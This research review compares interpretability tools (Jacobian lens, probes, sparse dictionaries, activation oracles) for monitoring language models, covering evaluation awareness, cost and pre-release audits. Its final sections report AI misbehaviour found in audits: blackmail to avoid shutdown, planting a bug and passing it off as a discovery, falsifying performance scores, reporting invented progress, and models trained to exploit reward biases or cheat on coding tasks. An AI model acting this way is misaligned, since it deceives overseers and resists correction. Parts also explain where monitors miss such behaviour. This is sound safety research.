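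A word can also appear in the lens when the task doesn't depend on it. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model changed its answer to questions about which language the passage was in and which famous author wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

For safety, the information the lens misses matters more than the irrelevant words it shows. The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before. If recognising an opportunity to cheat is more like classification than a two-step question,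 the lens might never show it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model could misbehave in well-practised ways without using the J-space.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours "coherent" features. These are, roughly, directions along which a small change grows strongly through later layers and has consistent effects. This could make a concept that matters only in unusual contexts hard to find, even if its name is a single token.

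### Typical errors of each reader

A lens tends to miss information that the model is unlikely to put into words, and it can show words that have no effect on the task. Probes more often decode information that the model doesn't use, or detect something that isn't there. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the Italian model Minerva-7B, a linear probe for false premises flagged 5 of 20 questions whose premises were true, and still flagged 4 at its best layer. The probe detected falsehood best at 32% of the model's depth, well before the layers where the lenses worked best, so the layer where a probe is most accurate is not necessarily where the model uses the information.

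Dictionaries can divide concepts wrongly. Korznikov and colleagues cite two faults of this kind, feature absorption and feature hedging. Absorption happens because training rewards a dictionary for keeping few features active. For a text about sarin, a good dictionary might activate one feature for sarin and another for chemical weapons. Training can instead produce a dictionary that includes the chemical weapons concept in the sarin direction and leaves the chemical weapons feature off, so that one fewer feature is active. A monitor that checks only the chemical weapons feature would then miss the text.

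Hedging is more likely when a dictionary has too few features. The dictionary may combine concepts that often occur together into one feature, so an alarm based on that feature could mean either concept is present. It may also have no feature for rare concepts. In Korznikov and colleagues' more realistic artificial data, even the best design recovered only 43% of the true features, and all the designs mostly found the most frequent ones. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where the most important concepts may be rare.

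### When correlation is enough for a monitor

A monitor that only flags conversations for a closer look doesn't need to detect information the model uses. If an activation reveals that a user wants help with a cyberattack, flagging the conversation is useful even if the model would have ignored that information. Similarly, in Khilar's backdoor experiment, the weight changes revealed part of the trigger even though the backdoor barely depended on them.

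Such a monitor should be judged by its error rates on new traffic. The text-only baseline remains important, but the random-network test is less so, because a probe that also worked on a random network would still be a working detector.

Correlation is not enough to explain why a model acted as it did, or to change its behaviour by editing a direction. Relying on correlation is also risky when conditions can change. For example, a probe for cheating may have learned to detect the clumsy code in which a model usually cheats. It could work perfectly until a new version of the model writes cleaner code, and the operator could not foresee the failure from the probe's earlier scores. A probe on a direction that causes the cheating would be more likely to keep working, though Shafran and Geva's results on context mean that it could also fail.

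A reading method can be a poor detector even when there is evidence that the model uses what the method reads. The J-lens does well in swap experiments, but in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), its best readout predicted a sign of test awareness that the model had been trained to show with a median AUROC of only 0.717.

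## Comparing readers where the answer is known

The median AUROC of 0.717 comes from one of the few studies to test lenses and probes on the same prompts against a known answer. Known answers are hard to get for test awareness. Asking a model whether it noticed a test changes its input, so its reply may not reflect what it had recognised before being asked. The source of a prompt isn't a reliable label either, because a model can mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, or a real user's jailbreak attempt for a test.

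Counting how often a model mentions being tested also gives a poor estimate of how often it can recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's results for two Claude models. When AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

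### A model that marks the tests it recognises

In that study, published in November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues built a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden property. They started from the open model Qwen3.5-27B and trained it in two stages:

1. They trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models called X100, which add the sign § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated.
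2. They collected the model's responses, had another language model delete any discussion of tests or of the sign from the reasoning, and trained the model to prefer the edited versions.

At test time, a system prompt told the model that it was an X100. Answers containing § were labelled "recognised a test", even when the reasoning did not mention a test.

The marker does seem to track the concept of evaluation. The model produced it on 99.7% of questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, but on only 0.1% when told in the system prompt that this was not an evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the model was told in the prompt that the conversation was an evaluation.

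Without such hints, the model reacted mainly to exam-like questions. Its marker correlated with the original model's written remarks that a question looked like a test (0.42), but not with remarks that the user might be testing it (−0.09). The marker therefore barely tracks what a reader designed to detect suspicion about the user's motives would measure. After the training, the model still described the question as test-like in 20% of its reasoning on one benchmark.

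### Probes, word lists and an oracle

Donnelly and colleagues built every reader on the original model, so none of them could learn what the marker meant. They took activations at 11 positions before the marker and measured how well each reader separated answers with § from answers without it.

Four of the ten probes were mean-difference directions computed from contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The other six were trained using the original model's written reasoning. Their positive examples were activations from just before a sentence that mentioned a test.

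Each of the 22 J-lens readouts measured how much probability the lens gave to a list of words. The longest list of evaluation words included "exam", "benchmark" and "graded". Some readouts subtracted the score of a second list, either deployment words such as "customer" and "genuine" or unrelated words such as "bicycle".

An *activation oracle* is a copy of a language model trained further to answer questions about activations. The user feeds an activation into the copy's first layer and types a question. Here the question was "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?", and the score was the difference between the logits of the two answers. Oracles are appealing because a new question needs no new labels or word list.

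All three kinds of reader did best at the last position before the model started its reasoning. The table gives AUROCs at that position for four benchmarks. WildChat contains real conversations with chatbots, BBH contains reasoning puzzles, and the other two contain harmful requests with hints that the requests might be tests.

| Reader | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
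| J-lens, evaluation words minus deployment words | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| J-lens, Anthropic's word list | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.519 | 0.446 | 0.531 |
| Best probe trained on written reasoning | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Probe from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Activation oracle, best version | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

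Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is reliable, which seems right. No reader in the table was clearly better than guessing on Triggers. The four contrastive probes had medians of 0.45 to 0.56, and all scored below 0.5 on WildChat, the benchmark closest to real use.

### How much of the ranking to believe

Based on the medians, the J-lens appears to be the best reader, followed by the probe and then the oracle. This order is much less certain than the overall failure.

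With four benchmarks, the median is the average of a reader's middle two scores. Those scores come from BBH and EvalAwareBench for the J-lens, but from WildChat and Triggers for the probe. Averaging all four scores gives 0.693 for the J-lens, 0.671 for the probe and 0.624 for the oracle. The order stays the same, but the J-lens's lead over the probe shrinks from 0.056 to 0.022.

The BBH scores are also hard to interpret. Each BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973, higher than any score in the table. A reader could therefore do well on BBH by detecting the prompt's format. Without BBH, the medians become 0.657 for the J-lens, 0.562 for the oracle and 0.527 for the probe, which puts the oracle ahead of the probe.

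A bigger problem is that Donnelly and colleagues picked the best J-lens readout after seeing the test results. Anthropic's list was already published, so someone could have chosen it beforehand, but it reached only 0.531. It takes the readout for "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracts the readout for 100 unrelated words. Those two words suit a staged scenario, such as a fake company with an email account to misuse, but not a multiple-choice question, so the low score may reflect the words more than the lens. Even so, an auditor who trusted the published list would have missed most of the signal.

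To check the probes, Donnelly and colleagues scored 12 neutral directions, choosing their layers in the same way as for the real probes. At the position where the best probe reached 0.661, the 95th percentile for the neutral directions was 0.692. A direction unrelated to evaluation can therefore match the best probe. The usual confidence intervals don't reveal this. The probe's interval on WildChat, 0.763 to 0.826, covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of prompts.

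The oracle is itself a language model, so it could give a plausible answer from what it already knows. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines this problem for methods that use one model to describe another's activations in words. Donnelly and colleagues ran a related control, giving the same activations and question to a copy of the oracle with its extra training switched off. The median score fell from 0.632 to 0.362. However, 0.632 was the best of 18 versions of the oracle, and the untrained copy reached 0.580 when it could also use its best version, so most of the apparent benefit of training came from comparing a selected score with an unselected one.

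The task may also have been harder than it looks, because the researchers fitted the readers on one model and applied them to another whose activations had shifted during training. A model might also recognise a test only partway through its reasoning, after the position where the readers worked best. This second explanation probably accounts for little, since running the same prompt again rarely changed whether the marker appeared. The researchers, however, consider the setting easy in several respects, because the cues are conspicuous.

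A direction that detects a concept poorly can still change the model's behavior, which is the reverse of the problem that Shafran and Geva found. The probe made from 16 prompt pairs had a median AUROC of 0.485, yet it was the most effective direction for steering. Pushing activations along it towards "evaluation" raised the marker rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%.

### Open-ended reading

The question in the marker study is yes-or-no, which suits a probe well. Lenses are meant for discovery, so they also need tests where the right answer is a word the reader isn't given. In *the logit lens zoo*, the blogger mischief (2026) recommends WorkspaceBench as a guide to the tasks such a reader should do well on. WorkspaceBench is a benchmark for lenses that read a model's *global workspace*, Gurnee and colleagues' name for the representations that a model can put into words and reason with.

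The researchers who developed the *R-lens* used five tasks of this kind, similar to those of Gurnee and colleagues. Each prompt implies a word without containing it in correct English:

| Task | Prompt | Word to find |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step question | The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun | Mars |
| Foreign language | The opposite of "grande", asked in Spanish | small |
| Association | A woman can't buy groceries without strangers pointing phones at her | fame |
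| Typo | A reservation at a favourite "resturant" | restaurant |
| Rhyme | A wagging tail comes through the fog | dog |

The score is the share of layers where the word appears among the lens's top ten tokens at a chosen position, averaged over the tasks. For the first two tasks, the researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly, which is sensible because a model that gets the answer wrong may never have worked out the intermediate step.

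The R-lens scores higher than the J-lens on this measure in larger models. Because the measure averages over layers, it rewards finding a word at an earlier layer. It does not penalize wrong words in the other nine places, so it does not measure false positives.

The same researchers used probes to estimate how early a lens could succeed. They trained each probe to distinguish ten concepts of one kind, such as ten famous athletes, and noted the first layer where it was at least 99% accurate. The R-lens found the answer closer to that layer than the J-lens did. For landmarks, the R-lens found it earlier than the probe did, so the probe's layer isn't a strict limit. The probe's task is also easier, because it chooses among ten names, while the lens has to rank the right name above nearly the whole vocabulary.

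A filter for spurious tokens, like the one Ayonrinde and Lindsey added to the J++ lens, can also raise a top-ten score. If three junk tokens occupy the top ten, deleting them moves a word from 13th place to 10th even though the underlying matrix hasn't improved. A comparison that counts top-ten appearances should apply the same filter to every lens.

### Words for danger before the model replies

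Two studies use the J-lens to compare how different models represent danger. In both, the known answer is about the prompt or the model's training history, not what the model recognised on a particular occasion.

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, propose a score for whether a model distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound alarming. They use 313 forbidden requests from the benchmark StrongREJECT and take the harmless ones from XSTest and a similar collection. For each prompt, they do the following:

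1. Run the model to the last position before its reply.
2. At every layer, record the top 100 tokens from the J-lens.
3. Count how many belong to a fixed list of safety words, which covers refusal, risk and illegality, and add up the counts over all layers.

The main score, SafetyAUC, is the AUROC of this count for separating dangerous prompts from harmless ones. A second version gives more weight to words near the top of the list. A word in first place counts as 1, and a word in 100th place counts as $1/\log_2 101$, about 0.15.

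A model may recognise danger and still be inclined to help, so the researchers calculate the same kind of score for words of compliance. They combine the two into a measure called safety headroom:

$$\text{SafetyAUC} - (\text{ComplAUC} - 0.5)$$

Suppose compressing a model leaves its SafetyAUC at 0.9 but raises its ComplAUC from 0.3 to 0.5. Its headroom then falls from 1.1 to 0.9, even though it detects danger as well as before.

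Prosvirnin and colleagues applied the method to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including one with weakened safety training and one with reinforced safety training. They tested each model at full precision and in two versions compressed to fewer bits per weight. They report that the score separates models with strong internal safety mechanisms from those with weak ones, and they checked the score against a separate grader that rates how harmful the models' replies are.

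Prosvirnin and colleagues argue that an AUC is robust to changes in the word list. It would not change if every count doubled, because the prompts would stay in the same order. But adding or removing words can change which prompts score higher, as the J-lens readouts for test awareness show. The researchers fixed their list before the evaluation, so they could not choose the words with the best test scores. However, the list contains only tokens they had already seen in readings from the models under study, so it may suit those models better than a new one, whose readings could express danger in other words.

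Another concern is that StrongREJECT and the harmless collections come from different authors and probably differ in style as well as danger. The J-lens can't learn this difference from labels as a probe would, but the words it returns may still reflect a prompt's topic and wording. A text-only classifier on the same prompts would be a useful baseline here too.

### Models with different histories

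*DANGERLENS*, published in October 2026, uses no fixed word list and gives both models in a comparison the same prompts. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of the older open model Qwen1.5 at each of three sizes. They gave one version safety training only. They first trained the other on 1,000 examples of harmful compliance, then gave it the same safety training. Both versions refused nearly all the harmful requests in HarmBench, so their outputs showed little sign of the difference in training.

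The researchers then ran 800 dangerous prompts, 100 for each of eight types of harm. At four points in each reply, they recorded the top 20 tokens from the J-lens at every layer. A language model judged whether each token was relevant to the prompt, and then whether it named a harmful goal or a means of achieving one. Tokens that only expressed caution didn't count. The judge couldn't see which model, layer or position a token came from.

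Human annotators checked 700 prompt-token pairs and confirmed 107 of the 110 tokens that the judge had marked as explicit hazard terms. This agreement supports the judge's clearest positive decisions, but it doesn't show how many relevant tokens the judge missed or whether it sorted goals and means correctly.

The previously exposed models had more dangerous words in their readings at all three sizes. The table gives the average difference per list for each method, based on one training run at each size.

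| Reading method | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens fitted to each version, top 20 tokens | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| The same, top 10 tokens | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.057 |
| Logit lens, top 20 tokens | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| One J-lens fitted to the untrained-for-safety original, top 20 tokens | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |

A difference of 0.1 means one extra dangerous word in every ten 20-word lists. This is large enough to compare groups of readings over 800 prompts, but far too small to classify a single conversation.

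Using one shared J-lens for both versions more than doubled the difference in the two larger models. This result is easier to interpret because, with a shared lens, any difference must come from the activations. Fitting the 4B lenses on different text barely changed the result.

When Yang and colleagues trained both versions on the same new harmful examples, the previously exposed models became unsafe faster. In one case, the J-lens gave "phishing" while the 4B model was refusing a request. After training on 200 harmful examples, the model answered the same request and used that word. The lens reading came before this training, so it could in principle have served as a warning. But with only three related models and a small average difference, it's unclear how well such a warning would work for a model with an unknown history.

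The comparison does not control for differences in wording between the two versions' replies. Each reading comes from a point in that version's own reply, so if one version refuses by explaining why phishing is harmful and the other only apologises, their readings may differ for that reason alone. Giving both versions an identical reply would test this.

### What a fair comparison requires

The marker study comes closest to a direct comparison of readers, but it doesn't use the same layers for each. It averages the J-lens over layers 24 to 58, chooses a separate layer for each probe, and reads the oracle at three depths. A fairer comparison would give each reader the same set of layers and choose among them using separate data. Using a single layer for every reader would be simpler, but that layer could work better for one reader than another.

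Readers also have to be compared at the same position. On BBH, the probe from 16 prompt pairs scored 0.931 at the last position before the reasoning and 0.427 at the start of the reasoning, so comparing one reader at its best position with another at a fixed position would be meaningless. The fitting procedure needs equal care, because skipping the first tokens of each prompt greatly changed the ranks in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*.

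Readers should also have the same labelled data. The best probe in the marker study was trained on about 1,600 examples, while the J-lens needed none, but choosing among 22 readouts by their test scores uses labels too. A practitioner with 50 labelled examples could use them to train a probe, or to choose a word list or the wording of an oracle's question. A useful comparison would give every method the same 50 examples and test them all on new cases, then repeat the test with no labels and with several hundred.

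Besides AUROCs, the comparison should report the share of positives each reader detects at the same false-positive rate. WildChat has about 1,700 conversations without the marker, so a 1% rate would allow about 17 false positives. With only 100, it would allow one, and a single unusual prompt could decide the result.

Finally, researchers should fix the word lists, questions, layers and positions before looking at the test labels. They can try many combinations on one set of prompts and report the best one's score on another. Each reader should get a similar number of attempts. In the marker study, the J-lens had 242 chances to produce a high score over the 11 positions, while the probes had 110. Running the same search with neutral directions or unrelated word lists would show how high a useless reader can score after that many attempts.

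## Counting the cost

Preparing a reader takes labels, fitting, training and checking, and running it takes a little more computation for every token. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, treat the running computation as the main practical concern because preparation is usually done only once. That makes sense for a service with millions of conversations, but an auditor who reads a few thousand texts from one model may need far more resources for preparation than for reading.

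### Operations per token

As an illustration, suppose a model has 27 billion parameters, 46 layers, activations of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. All of these sizes except the vocabulary come from a similar estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 54 billion operations. This leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

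A dot product with one direction takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, roughly 8,000 operations in total. The readers in the table differ widely in how many times they repeat this step.

| Reader | Operations per token | Share of the model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, one layer | 8,000 | 0.00002% |
| Probe on all 46 layers | 377,000 | 0.0007% |
| WeightWatch, 40 directions per layer | 15 million | 0.03% |
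| Lens scores for 1,000 chosen words, all layers | 377 million | 0.7% |
| Dictionary encoder with 65,536 features, one layer | 0.54 billion | 1% |
| Full-vocabulary lens, one layer | 1.2 billion | 2.3% |
| Full-vocabulary lens, all layers | 57 billion | 105% |

The compute in the last row is roughly that of a second forward pass (a full run of the model). A Jacobian lens takes slightly more compute than the table shows because it first multiplies the activation by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which adds 34 million operations per layer, or less than 3%.

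By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the all-layer probe. The classifier has to process the text from the beginning, while the probe uses activations that the main model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues' figure for Gemini, a saving of over 10,000 times, is of the same order of magnitude.

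### Folding a word into one direction

The table has low-compute and high-compute rows for the same lens because a user who has chosen a word in advance can do most of the computation beforehand. Someone watching for "bomb" can calculate its lens direction once and store it. The raw score then takes one dot product per token at each layer, the same as a probe. Adding up the raw scores of a whole word list takes no more computation, because the sum of several dot products with one activation is a single dot product with the sum of the directions.

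The saving shrinks if the user needs a more exact number:

- *Raw score:* about 8,000 operations. This is enough to rank the watched words against each other at one position.
- *Exact logit:* about 34 million operations, because the final normalisation depends on the whole transformed vector.
- *Exact probability or rank:* about 1.26 billion operations, because both depend on the score of every other token.

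Many of the published tests use the kind of readout that takes more computation. The J-lens readouts for test awareness measured probabilities, and the safety-word counts in *Silent Alarm* used the top 100 tokens. An operator who replaces these measures with raw scores to save computation would have to measure the error rates again.

*Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis of the method's cost, points out that the shortcut of applying softmax to the watched words alone produces false alarms. Suppose a monitor watches "bomb", "gun" and "knife", and a question about the weather gives them scores of 0.1, 0 and 0. Softmax over these three words divides a total probability of 1 among them, so "bomb" gets 36%, whereas it would get almost nothing over the whole vocabulary.

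The compute needed at run time therefore depends more on whether the task is watching for a named concept or open-ended reading than on whether the tool is a lens or a probe. For sparse dictionaries, the design determines whether checking one feature takes less compute than reading them all. Checking one feature takes a single dot product in a JumpReLU dictionary, but in a TopK dictionary it requires computing the values of all 65,536 features.

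Open-ended reading also adds little computation if it happens rarely. Prosvirnin and colleagues apply their lens only at the last position before the reply. In a conversation of 1,000 tokens, reading all 46 layers once would add about 0.1% to the model's computation. They note that this replaces several hundred steps of generating a reply and having a second model grade it. An audit can skip both, but a live service still has to generate the reply, so it skips only the grading.

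Operation counts are a rough guide to time. *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that on GPT-2 medium, computing scores for 100 words accounted for 0.17% of the operations but slowed generation by about 1.2%, because starting any extra calculation on a GPU takes a moment. Full-vocabulary readings took much less time than expected from their operation count, probably because the test ran one conversation at a time, which left the GPU partly idle. A busy server may not have that spare capacity.

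Lenses also look compute-heavy on GPT-2 medium, because a small model's vocabulary is large relative to the rest of the model. A full reading of one layer takes 17% as many operations as a forward pass, compared with 2.3% in the illustration.

### Fitting a Jacobian lens

Fitting the lens takes one backward pass (a run of backpropagation) per prompt for each of the 4,096 entries of the final vector. That makes about 410,000 passes for 100 prompts and 4.1 million for 1,000. Each backward pass here takes about as much computation as a forward pass, because fitting doesn't require derivatives for the weights. With prompts of 128 tokens, the 100-prompt fit takes about as much computation as running the model on 52 million tokens of text.

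Fitting a lens to GPT-2 medium with 100 prompts took 40 minutes on a single L4, a modest data-centre GPU. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* documents a fit for all 65 layers of Inkling, a large open model from Thinking Machines. The fit used 250 prompts and took 18.6 hours on two servers with eight H200 GPUs each, or about 300 GPU-hours. At the same rate, 10 prompts would take about 12 GPU-hours and 1,000 prompts would take about 1,200.

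The main way to reduce the work of fitting is therefore to use fewer prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a J-lens fitted on 10 prompts already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more prompts brought only modest gains. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* considers a 10-prompt fit feasible even for frontier models.

Early layers need more data. On GPT-2 medium, the error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, and layer 4 had about four times the error of layer 20, so matching layer 20's accuracy at layer 4 would take about 16 times as many prompts. The earliest layer needed also determines how much compute each pass takes, because backpropagation has to go through all the later layers to reach it. Computing the matrices for those later layers takes almost no extra compute. Someone who needs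 only the middle layers can stop backpropagation there.

Folding can also reduce the compute needed for fitting. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which traces predictions back to the words in the prompt, notes that a full Jacobian needs one backward pass per dimension, but a single direction is often enough. To watch for one word, someone can backpropagate from the dot product of the final vector with that word's unembedding row. This takes one backward pass per prompt instead of 4,096, and the averaged result is the word's J-lens direction. The saving disappears if the list of words to watch for grows to thousands.

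*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) uses another shortcut. It backpropagates from random mixtures of the final vector's entries and combines the results into an estimate of the whole matrix. The user can choose the number of passes, but using fewer increases the random error, and halving that error takes four times as many passes.

The method in *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also avoids fitting. It sends each activation through the model's own remaining layers while restricting what it can gather from other positions. On two models, fitting a J-lens took 18 and 44 times as long as preparing this method and reading all the test texts with it. But for a 46-layer model, the main version uses about as much compute as 47 forward passes to read every layer of a text. By their formula, a J-lens fitted on 100 prompts would use less compute overall after about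 8,700 texts. The new method is therefore better for a small audit but impractical for a monitor. Gu and colleagues judge readings mainly by how well they match the model's output, though, so it's unclear whether the method is as good at revealing intermediate steps.

### Lenses for whole phrases

Gong and colleagues compared the cost of three lenses that can name concepts that span several tokens, all on Qwen3.6-27B. The three were their own Concept Lens, the template lens and the oracle lens. The oracle lens uses one model trained to describe activations in free-form phrases and another trained to turn those phrases back into activations.

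| Lens | Layers covered | Preparation, A100 GPU-hours | Paid API calls | Storage | Typical time per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens | 52 | 0.05–0.1 | None | 5 GiB | 4.4 s |
| Template lens | 52 | 20–30 | $1,500–2,000 | 43 GiB | 0.56 s |
| Oracle lens | 1 | 2,000–4,000 | None | 169 GiB | 5.1 s |

The oracle lens figure is an extrapolation from partial training runs. The other two figures leave out the compute needed to fit the J-lens that both methods start from. For the illustrative model, fitting a J-lens on 100 prompts would take about 6 to 21 hours on an A100 running at 12% to 40% of its peak speed. The Concept Lens therefore takes almost no additional compute if a J-lens is already available. Otherwise, it takes perhaps a fifth to a half as much compute as the template lens.

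The Concept Lens also does more of its computation when reading a prompt. If both lenses ran on one A100, the template lens's faster readings would make up for its extra GPU preparation time after roughly 19,000 to 28,000 prompts.

### Labels, dictionaries and checking

Fitting a probe is quick, so its one-off cost usually depends on the labels. Cunningham and colleagues labelled the data for their all-layer probe with scores from an existing classifier. They found that labels from their synthetic data pipeline worked about as well, and that a quarter of the dataset was enough. Labels are cheap for a company that already has such a classifier or pipeline, but others would have to build one or pay people to label examples.

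Some labels take a lot of computation to produce because they describe the model instead of the text. Yang, Wu and colleagues trained probes to predict how likely a model is to answer a question correctly. Running such a probe takes less computation than generating one token, but to measure the true likelihood, they sampled 100 replies to each test question.

A dictionary needs no labels but much more text than a lens. Running the illustrative model on a billion training tokens would take 19 times as much computation as the 100-prompt J-lens fit, or about half that if the dictionary reads a middle layer and the run stops there. Training a dictionary of 65,536 features adds about 3 billion operations per token, which is small by comparison. Another model then has to name the features, which at 2,000 tokens per feature would mean processing about 131 million tokens for a single layer.

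Every reading method needs labelled cases for checking, even those that need none for fitting. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless cases with no alarms. Tests against determined attackers take more work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours trying to break the monitoring system that contains their probe. For a probe that needs almost no compute to run, this kind of work can easily be the largest expense.

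### Storage and access

At two bytes per number, the illustrative all-layer probe takes less than half a megabyte. The J-lens matrices take 34 MB per layer, or 1.5 GB in total, and a dictionary takes about 1.1 GB per layer. Storing a lens direction for every token in the vocabulary would take 57 GB across all layers, so it is better to keep the matrices and store directions only for the watched words.

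Training data can take up far more space than the finished reader. Storing the activations for 8,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes 33 GB for one layer and 1.5 TB for all 46. Averaging each example's activations across its tokens before saving them reduces this 500-fold, but rules out probes that learn which tokens to emphasise.

Access to the model can matter more than any of these requirements. All the methods need activations, which a customer who can only send prompts doesn't have. Probes and dictionaries need nothing else from the model, while the logit lens also needs the unembedding matrix. Fitting a J-lens requires backpropagating through the whole model, which software built only for running models may not support. The Inkling fit used compressed weights and needed special code to pass derivatives through them. For some open models, people can download a fitted lens from collections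 such as *jacobian lens* instead of fitting their own.

### Moving to a new model

A new model has different activations, so every reader has to be refitted, but some of the earlier work carries over. Labels that describe a text, such as whether a request is dangerous, remain valid, so the operator only has to run the examples through the new model and fit the probe again. If the labels describe the old model's behaviour, the operator also has to collect new ones. A J-lens has to be fitted again from scratch. A dictionary has to be retrained and its features named again, so it takes the most work to maintain for a developer who releases models often.

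Researchers often avoid refitting when the new model is a further-trained version of the old one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a lens fitted on the base version of Olmo-3-7B with 616 texts to read both that version and three later ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fits one lens on 24 short texts from the original Qwen3-8B and uses it to read every model in the study.

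Reusing a lens is riskier after a long training run. Gu and colleagues found that the logit lens matched the model's output less and less well during initial training, as the middle layers moved away from the output's coordinates. An old J-lens could become outdated in a similar way. It takes fairly little compute to check this by fitting a new one on 10 prompts and comparing the two on a few familiar texts.

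## Auditing a model before release

Before a company releases a model, it usually tests the model on difficult scenarios and investigates any behaviour that looks wrong. Lenses and other open-ended readers suit this work because the auditor often doesn't know what the problem is, and so can't train a probe for it. The auditor may also have only a few dozen strange transcripts, so even a slow reader is usable, and there is time to follow up an odd word.

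### The procedure

A sensible audit with such a reader has five steps:

1. Choose transcripts in which the model did something unexpected or had a reason to misbehave. Add ordinary transcripts for comparison.
2. Read several layers and positions, especially where the model commits to an action, such as just before a reply or a tool call.
3. Write down a hypothesis and a result that would count against it.
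4. Test it by removing or swapping a direction, or by editing the prompt.
5. Confirm it with a method that doesn't depend on the same reader.

An investigation of Claude Opus 4.6 followed most of these steps. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined a case where a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night and the model replied in Russian. They used a tool that describes activations in sentences, and its descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

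The auditors began to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they then found such examples in the training data. This is unusually good confirmation, because anyone can inspect the examples without trusting the tool that reads the activations.

### J-lens audits of Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to six scenarios from Anthropic's audits. In one, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read about the affair, the lens gave "leverage" and "scandal". At the shutdown announcement it gave "threat" and "survival". The lens had already given "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

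To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens from the middle layers at every position. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the removal. With the directions removed, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs (7%).

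The 95% confidence interval for the higher rate is roughly 4% to 12%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, although six similar prompts are a narrow sample. This suggests that a perfect score on this test overstated how safely the model would behave if it believed the situation was real. But in most runs it still refused for ethical reasons, so recognising the test was only part of why it behaved well. Nanda's earlier objection that the removal changes what the model writes was about this experiment. Removing 28 unrelated directions of similar strength would help show how much of the change came from general damage to the model.

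The other five cases are readings without an intervention. In one, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" at the comma where the model changed its approach and "fake" at the word "add", before the model's text mentioned deception. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and "manipulation" appeared as it wrote the false values. An auditor could have caught both from the model's actions, so the readings mainly help distinguish deliberate deception from a mistake.

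The lens was more informative when Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left these results out of its answer and reported invented progress instead. When applied to the model's activations on the search results, the lens produced the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud". This suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection but did not say so in its reply.

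### Two models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on two model organisms. Researchers had trained one to believe that reward models, which score answers during training, have fixed biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

The J-lens's top 25 tokens regularly included "reward" and "bias" at the start of the misaligned model's replies, even for unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the misaligned model.

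The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers compared a normal version with versions from three stages of its training, using 40 ordinary coding prompts, and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared among the top ten tokens. When the prompt asked for a function to check credit-card numbers, the normal model's readings included words such as "code" and "request", while the other versions' readings included "fake" and "secretly". The difference was clearest when the researchers made the reply begin with "I".

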